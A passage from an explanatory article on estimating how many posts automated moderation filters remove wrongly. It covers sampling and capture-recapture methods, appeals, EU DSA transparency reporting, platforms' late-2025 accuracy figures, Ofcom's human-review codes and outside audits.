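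total mistakes = mistakes found by appeals × mistakes found by the audit / mistakes found by both

The method assumes that the audit is equally likely to find a mistake whether or not an appeal has found it. Agarwal and colleagues expect this to fail, because an obvious mistake is more likely both to prompt an appeal and to be recognised in an audit. Suppose half the 40,000 wrongful removals in the running example are obvious and half are subtle. The audit covers 10,000 random removals, and its reviewers recognise every obvious mistake but only half of the subtle ones:

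| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Reversed after an appeal | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrongful removals in the audit sample | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Recognised by the audit | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Recognised by the audit and reversed | 50 | 5 | 55 |

The capture-recapture estimate is 6,000 × 300 / 55, or about 32,700 mistakes, which is 18% too low. The audit alone would give 30,000, so using the overlap helps a little here, but nobody could tell from the records how much error remained. If the reviewers also called 3% of rightful removals wrongful, the estimate would rise to about 64,000.

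Medical researchers face the same problem. In *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) point out that severe cancer cases are more likely to appear in both death certificates and hospital records. They show that the lists alone can't establish a single total. Researchers also have to assume something about how the lists are related, and a weaker assumption gives a range instead of one number.

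*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes another source of overlap. The hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it elsewhere, so the same cases tend to reach both lists and the estimated total is too low. Something similar could happen on a platform if the same staff handled appeals and audits.

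Capture-recapture works if one list is a random sample and reviewers judge every case correctly. Even then, the overlap may be too small to be useful. A sample of 1,000 from the running example would contain about 40 wrongful removals, six of which the platform would have reversed on appeal. If the overlap were three instead of six, the estimate would be 80,000, and if it were nine, the estimate would be about 26,700. The random sample alone gives a more stable estimate.

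### One bad entry in a match bank

Appeals are much better than a modest sample at finding a rare fault that affects many similar posts. For example, users won 98% of their 215 appeals over the Colombian police cartoon. Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter this kind of bank, but the cartoon still got in.

The total number of times the cartoon was removed is secret, so suppose it was 2,000 out of a million removals that month. A random sample of 1,000 removals would contain two copies of the cartoon on average, and about 41% of samples would contain one or none. A single copy would look like any other mistake. The check against the error budget would not help either, because 210 reversals are only 0.02% of a million removals.

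Grouping the appeals by image makes the fault obvious. In the running example, users win about 17% of their appeals, so five unrelated appeals would all succeed only about one time in 6,600. Five successful appeals in a row against removals of the same image are therefore a good reason to check the bank, long before the number reaches 215.

Detecting the fault was not enough in the Colombian case. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but the company had still not reviewed the image a month later, when the Board raised the case. The user who went to the Board had lost an appeal to Meta, which upheld the removal under a different rule. A platform that looked only at that appeal would have concluded that the filter was right.

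The Board recommended that Meta recheck banked images with high rates of appeal and reversal, and set time limits for doing so. Meta agreed to the first recommendation in part. It said that for some established banks, staff pick out entries with many appeals within 48 hours for reviewers to reconsider. Its "appeals circuit breaker" takes account of both successful and unsuccessful appeals, which should stop a few wrongly granted appeals from disabling a correct entry. In 2023 some banks still lacked these features.

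Even one appeal can help engineers find a fault that affects many other posts. After the Brazilian breast cancer case, Meta improved how Instagram's software uses context, including words in images. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 posts to human reviewers when the software would previously have removed them.

Appeals can't reveal faults that nobody contests, so auditors should also run targeted searches. They might review the match-bank entries that cause the most removals, or look for health terms among nudity removals in a language with few appeals. Evidence from Pinterest on rule-breaking posts that stay up suggests that user complaints miss many problems. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the share of views that went to such posts.

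### Combining appeals, searches and the sample

In the simplest design, auditors use the random sample to estimate the share of removals that were wrongful, and use appeals and targeted searches only to find faults in the filter. Adding the search results to the sample without weights would inflate the estimate, as happens when auditors oversample doubtful removals and forget the weights.

Confirmed mistakes from a search can still raise the minimum, as long as the platform counts each removal only once. If it confirms that all 2,000 removals of the cartoon were wrongful, it can count them all instead of only the 210 that users successfully appealed.

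Known mistakes can also enter the estimate itself if auditors weight them properly. Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, give the example of a retirement community that offers voluntary tests for a disease. Volunteers are more likely than other residents to be ill, so their results can't show how common the disease is. But if staff then test a random sample of all residents, they can count the cases they already know about and use the sample to estimate the rest. Kim and Tam (2020), in *Data integration by combining big data and survey sample data*, use the same principle to combine large, unrepresentative datasets with random surveys. For removals, the formula is:

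total mistakes = known mistakes + other removals × share of mistakes among the other removals in the sample

In the running example, the 6,000 reversed removals are the known mistakes. A random sample of 1,000 contains about six of them and 994 other removals, 34 of which are wrongful. The estimated number of wrongful removals is 6,000 + 994,000 × 34 / 994, or 40,000. The formula needs no assumption about who appeals. Wrongly rejected appeals do not bias the estimate either, because those posts stay among the other removals and can still be drawn in the sample.

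Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, tested this approach on the records of 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 patients whose cancer had returned. A random sample of 200 patients included 12 of these and 19 new cases. The researchers compared three estimates of the total:

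| Method | Estimated recurrences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 159.5 | 113 to 206 |
| Capture-recapture | 159.0 | 120 to 263 |
| Known cases plus random sample | 161.5 | 130 to 204 |

All three methods gave similar totals, but capture-recapture had the widest interval and the combined method the narrowest.

*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a version for cases where some reversals did not correct a mistake. Auditors multiply the number of reversals by the share that did correct one, then add the estimate for the other removals. In the example with imperfect appeal reviewers, 77% of the 6,240 reversals corrected a mistake, or about 4,800. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 352 other wrongful removals, each representing 100, so the total is again 40,000. The sample would also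 contain about 62 reversals, which audit reviewers could use to estimate the 77%.

The gain in precision depends on how many mistakes the platform already knows about. In the running example, the platform has found only 15% of them through appeals, so the margin of error for a sample of 1,000 shrinks from 1.2 percentage points to 1.1.

The combined method also creates a timing problem. The platform should restore wrongly removed posts as soon as an audit finds them, but the users who posted them then have no reason to appeal. If the platform restores all 40 in the sample before anyone appeals, the formula treats them as typical of removals that users never contest, and the estimate rises from 40,000 to about 46,000. Avoiding this would mean leaving the posts down for the whole appeal period, which is six months in the EU. A gain of a tenth of a percentage point does not justify that delay,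 so the platform should restore the posts and base its estimate on the random sample alone.

Combining the figures is more worthwhile after a search has found one very large fault, such as the 10,000 copies of the cartoon in the invented week. Software can identify every copy without waiting for appeals, which avoids the timing problem. Counting the copies separately improves precision about as much as giving them their own stratum did.

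## Publishing the result, acting on it and having it checked

In the first month of the running example, the platform could truthfully call its filter 96% accurate (its precision), 99.4% accurate (the share of removals the platform did not reverse) or 83% accurate (the share of appeals the platform rejected). Readers need to know which of these measures a published percentage uses and which removals it covers.

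### A statement that others can check

Suppose the auditors gave each language 500 reviews. The platform could publish this:

> From 1 to 31 May our filter removed 1,000,000 public posts, 800,000 in language A and 200,000 in language B. These figures include blocked uploads and matches with known images, but exclude private messages, closed accounts and child abuse images. We drew 500 removals at random from each language, whether or not the user had appealed. Two reviewers judged each post against the rules in force on the day of removal, without knowing the filter's score or the outcome of any appeal. An expert settled disagreements. Reviewers found 10 wrongful removals in language A (2.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 3.6%) and 60 in language B (12.0%, 9.4% to 15.1%). Weighted by the number of removals, the overall share is 4.0% (2.9% to 5.1%), or about 40,000 posts. The intervals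 do not allow for reviewers' mistakes. A separate table gives the results for each rule. On 1 April we set a limit of 3% wrongful removals for each language. We exceeded it in language B, but the sample is too small to show whether we met it in language A. Users have appealed 34,800 of these removals, and we have reversed 6,000. We did not use these appeal numbers in the estimate.

Readers can redo the calculation from the counts in the statement and would notice if the platform had forgotten the weights. A technical appendix can list the random seed, the filter versions, and the numbers of missing and disputed posts, and explain how the audit treated copies.

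Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar minimum for a published account, including how many removals users could appeal and whether each accuracy figure came from a sample, complaints or an unsupported assertion. They point out that platforms already hold most of this information. Platforms would mainly need to add a target set in advance.

When a platform changes a definition, it should publish one period's result under both the old and the new definitions. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of the change in the result comes from the filter and how much from the new definition.

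### Correcting the mistakes

The platform should restore the 70 posts, tell the users, and cancel any penalties that followed from the removals. But the 70 represent about 40,000 wrongful removals, so restoring only these would leave more than 99.8% of the mistakes uncorrected. Staff therefore need to find out what caused each of the 70 mistakes and look for other removals with the same cause.

If a match bank caused the mistake, the right fix depends on the kind of match. The software compares hashes, which are short codes calculated from images. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also matches similar pictures, such as cropped versions. The bank entry is wrong if an exact copy of the image is permitted. If only a similar picture is permitted, the entry may be right and the matching too loose, and in that case deleting the entry would let users post the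 prohibited image again. For intimate images shared without consent, Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) treat a wrong perceptual match as grounds for removing the entry only if the provider reasonably believes that the two hashes match exactly.

A search for similar removals will also find some that were correct. Suppose it finds 3,000 posts, and reviewers judge 95 of a random 100 to be permitted. Restoring them all would put back about 150 posts that break the rules. That may be acceptable for mild profanity but not for threats, which reviewers should check one by one.

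Changing the threshold involves a similar choice. In the running example, 100,000 removed posts barely reached the threshold, and 22,000 of them were removed wrongly. If the platform left all 100,000 up, it would avoid those 22,000 mistakes but also leave up 78,000 posts that break the rules. It could instead send all 100,000 to human reviewers. At a minute each, that would take about 1,670 hours a month, or the work of ten or eleven full-time staff. Of the 900,000 posts that the filter still removed by itself, 2% would be wrongful removals.

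Sometimes the rule needs to change. When Instagram's short guidelines left out an exception that the Community Standards contained, users could not tell what was allowed, and better software would not have fixed that. If experts keep disagreeing about the same phrase in a rule, policy staff should rewrite it before engineers retrain the filter.

The platform then has to measure again on a fresh sample. The old one is no longer a fair test, because engineers may have fixed just the mistakes it contained. Even a fresh sample can make the repair look more effective than it was if the platform chose what to repair by picking the worst result. Suppose 20 languages all have a true wrongful-removal share of 4%, and reviewers judge 100 removals in each. The worst language will show about 8% on average, by chance. Its next sample will average 4% even if nobody changes the filter.

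This matters less for language B, where the first result was far above the limit. Auditors need about 350 reviews before the repair and another 350 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 6%. They should also sample posts that the new version leaves up, since the filter may have improved its precision by removing fewer posts.

### What EU law requires

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Under Article 42(2)(c), platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must break the accuracy indicators down by official language. According to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*, these platforms report twice a year and other services once.

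Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 added standard templates for transparency reports. Platforms had to start collecting data for them on 1 July 2025, and the first reports were due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. As quoted by Agarwal and colleagues, the regulation requires "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and the method of calculation.

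Requiring platforms to disclose their method is an improvement, but the regulation does not specify which method they must use. Agarwal and colleagues find that a platform could use a reviewed sample or complaint outcomes, or give only a description in words. In the running example, the platform could report its accuracy as either 96% or 99.4%, as long as it explained the calculation. The law also does not require a target, so a platform that discloses a poor result has not broken any promise.

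Davy criticised the DSA for asking mainly for counts of removals and appeals, and traced this to a 2020 consultation in which the Commission asked companies which figures they already published. The final list of required figures closely resembles the one in that questionnaire. Davy also wrote that Meta did not publish its own estimates of precision, but it has done so since December 2025. Davy wrote that the implementing regulation "did not touch on metric definitions" and thought precision and recall unlikely to appear in the standard reports. But the regulation already named both, although it left their calculation open, and platforms now report them. Davy's objection that the DSA requires such figures only for automated systems, and not for decisions made by people, is still correct.

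### The figures for late 2025

Trujillo and colleagues compiled these results from the first reports under the template, for July to December 2025:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | none |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | by country |
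| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | by country |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.35% | 0.15% | by country |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | by country |

Accuracy is the least informative of the three measures. On the invented platform with a million posts a week, the filter wrongly removes 1,000 posts and misses 3,000, so it classifies 99.6% of posts correctly. A filter that removed nothing would classify 98.8% correctly, because only 12,000 posts break the rules. Facebook's figures are possible for the same reason. A filter can miss nearly half of all violations and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100% if no more than about 1% of posts break the rules.

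YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user content is hard to take literally. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on such content. If all of them were automatic removals, that recall would imply about 17 billion rule-breaking items in six months. It seems more likely that the recall was calculated from two different sets of content.

The reliability of TikTok's 97.6% precision figure depends on the size of the sample and how it was chosen. If the figure came from 500 reviews, the confidence interval for the share of wrongful removals would run from 1.4% to 4.1%, or 3.6 million to 10.7 million mistakes among the 259 million actions TikTok reported. With 50,000 reviews, the interval would narrow to between 2.3% and 2.5%. Neither interval would be valid if TikTok had calculated the figure from appeals rather than a random sample.

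The change in TikTok's published accuracy shows why the method of measurement matters. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, without defining it. Under the template, accuracy for the next six months was 91.8%. If the two figures were comparable, the share of wrong decisions would have risen tenfold, from 0.8% to 8.2%. A new definition is a much more likely explanation than such a sharp decline in the filter's accuracy, especially as TikTok's earlier error rates came from appeals.

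Trujillo and colleagues compare the platforms' numbers but not the methods behind them, so the table cannot be used to rank the filters. Meta's worldwide precision for the first half of 2026 was about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. These figures come from reviewed samples, but readers cannot use them to extend the table into 2026 because they include human decisions and cover far more than the EU.

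The study found problems with the reports from all eight platforms. Three gave their accuracy figures by country, although the template asks for languages. A country figure can hide a failure in a minority language, such as Hungarian in Romania. Pinterest gave no breakdown. It is unclear which breakdown LinkedIn gave, because the study says it was by language in one place and by country in another.

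Platforms were also inconsistent in reporting which decisions were automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no records in the EU's database as fully automated. Pinterest reported very high levels of full automation but marked 99% of its decisions in the database as partly automated. This affects precision, because a platform could improve its figure by classing its filter's doubtful removals as partly human and leaving them out of the calculation.

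Trujillo and colleagues scored each platform's reports from 1 to 5 for format, consistency and completeness. Facebook, Instagram and X had the highest weighted average, 4.67, and YouTube had the lowest, 3.5. Despite its top score for reports, X scored only 1 for its database records. The scores do not measure whether the accuracy figures are true. Snapchat received full marks for consistency despite the mismatch between its accuracy and its other two figures.

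The researchers recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks before publication. These checks could easily test whether accuracy, precision and recall are compatible. Such a test would have caught the incompatible figures Snapchat published, though passing it would not prove that figures are correct.

### Human review under the UK codes

Ofcom's codes of practice call for human review of certain kinds of automatically detected content, but they set no percentage. According to the UK government, a provider that follows all the relevant measures counts as having complied, but providers may instead take other measures if they can show that these work as well.

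Under Ofcom's consolidated draft code of June 2026, human moderators should review "an appropriate proportion" of the content that hash matching detects as child abuse images. The provider should record the proportion it intends to review, the number of reviews and the number of false positives. It should also check the technology's performance at least every six months.

These records will not necessarily give the share of removals that were wrong, because under the code providers should first review the content that is more likely to be a false positive. Suppose software detects 10,000 images, 100 of them wrongly. Moderators review the 1,000 most doubtful and find 80 of the mistakes. False positives make up 8% of the reviewed images but only 1% of all the detected images. Reviewing doubtful cases first is sensible, but the provider should also review a random sample of the other 9,000 if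 it wants to estimate the overall error rate.

The June amendments apply the same phrase, "an appropriate proportion", to intimate images. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) separates review that decides individual cases from review that tests the system. Testing the system may involve reassessing a sample of detected content, and Ofcom expects more of this review where a provider has less confidence in its technology. The guidance also recommends looking at content the software missed, and mentions stratified sampling for this purpose. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images.

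In a 16 November 2026 update to its *Statement* (2025), Ofcom recommended hash matching to detect terrorism content, and technology that can find previously unknown child abuse images. Those measures still had to go through Parliament. Ofcom plans to consult next spring on detecting a broader range of harms.

In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, Smith (2025) objected that an earlier version of the broader proposals described an evaluation process without setting concrete limits on how the technology should perform. Smith argued that obligations affecting freedom of expression need to be clear and certain. The wording on human review has a similar weakness, because one provider could review 1% of its matches and another 50%, and both could call the proportion appropriate.

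### Checking a platform's own figures

A platform that audits itself chooses the sample, the reviewers and the definitions, so it can get a convenient result without falsifying anything. A smaller sample, for example, gives a wider interval, which is less likely to show that the platform missed its target.

An appeals-based figure is even easier to improve. If the platform in the running example granted half as many appeals, it could report 99.7% instead of 99.4%, but 3,000 more permitted posts would stay down.

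Declaring a target in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but the platform may choose a target it can't miss, such as a limit of 10% when it expects a wrongful-removal share of 4%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring the platform to publish the target its managers actually use and to give a reason for every revision. Publishing previous results beside the target would also show readers that 10% was generous. The platform has to fix the population along with the target, or it could meet the target by moving difficult removals out of scope.

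Checking a target for every rule in every language would take a lot of reviewers' time. With ten rules and 24 languages, 500 reviews for each combination would take 2,000 hours at a minute per review, even if only one person reviewed each post. Agarwal and colleagues would require targets only for combinations with enough removals, and would have the platform publish the share of combinations that have a target. That is practical, but it leaves small languages with the least protection. A less precise annual target for each of these languages would be better than none.

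Under Ofcom's code, large services and those with several kinds of risk should set and record targets for the accuracy of their moderation, then measure their performance against them. The measure does not include publishing the targets or the results. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) sought views on minimum accuracy standards for technologies that the regulator could require platforms to use against certain illegal content.

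An outside standard stops a platform from setting itself an easy target, but a single minimum for precision would be unfair because precision depends on how many posts break the rules. The invented filter had a precision of 90% on one set of posts and 47% in a community where fewer people broke the rules, even though its recall and false positive rate were the same in both. A regulator would have to set the minimum for a particular use or test every filter on the same posts.

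Outside auditors can look for problems that the platform would prefer not to measure. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale, Starting with Israel and Palestine* calls for regular audits by professionals who would get access to platform data under strict privacy rules and apply agreed standards. People from the groups most affected by moderation would help write those standards.

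A review that Meta commissioned shows how much a single outside study can miss. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility examined Meta's moderation in Israel and Palestine in May 2021 and found more mistaken removals per user for Arabic content than for Hebrew content. That finding was valuable, but the review covered one exceptional month, when Meta was paying unusually close attention to the region. The consultants lacked some of the relevant data and, because they did the review only once, could not compare the crisis with ordinary periods. Per-user figures also do not give the share of removals that were wrongful, since one group may post more or have more removals of every kind.

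Researcher access can fill some of these gaps. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, and Davy hopes it will let them examine companies' internal precision estimates. Researchers may study a language or rule that the company has neglected. However, they work on their own schedules with their own methods, so their studies will rarely produce a regular series. They would also need to see removed posts, which may contain private information, so the platform may reasonably insist that they work inside its secure systems.

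The useful check that takes the least work is for an outsider to review part of the platform's sample again. In the model statement, the platform's reviewers approved 930 of the 1,000 sampled removals. A platform has little reason to exaggerate its mistakes, so the outsider should concentrate on those 930. Suppose 15 of them were wrongful removals that the reviewers missed. A random 200 would have about a 97% chance of including at least one, which the outsider would still have to recognise. At a minute per post, the review would take less than three and a half hours, plus training and secure access.

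The outsider has to choose the 200 posts after the platform has submitted its verdicts, or the platform's staff could take special care over those posts. Ideally the outsider also controls the original draw. The platform would first deposit a cryptographic hash of its complete list of removals, which would reveal any later change to the list without exposing the posts. A public random number announced afterwards, such as a lottery result, would then seed the draw. This would prevent the platform from trying several samples and keeping the best, but it could still leave removals off the list before depositing the hash. To catch that, the outsider would have to check the list against user notices and refused uploads.
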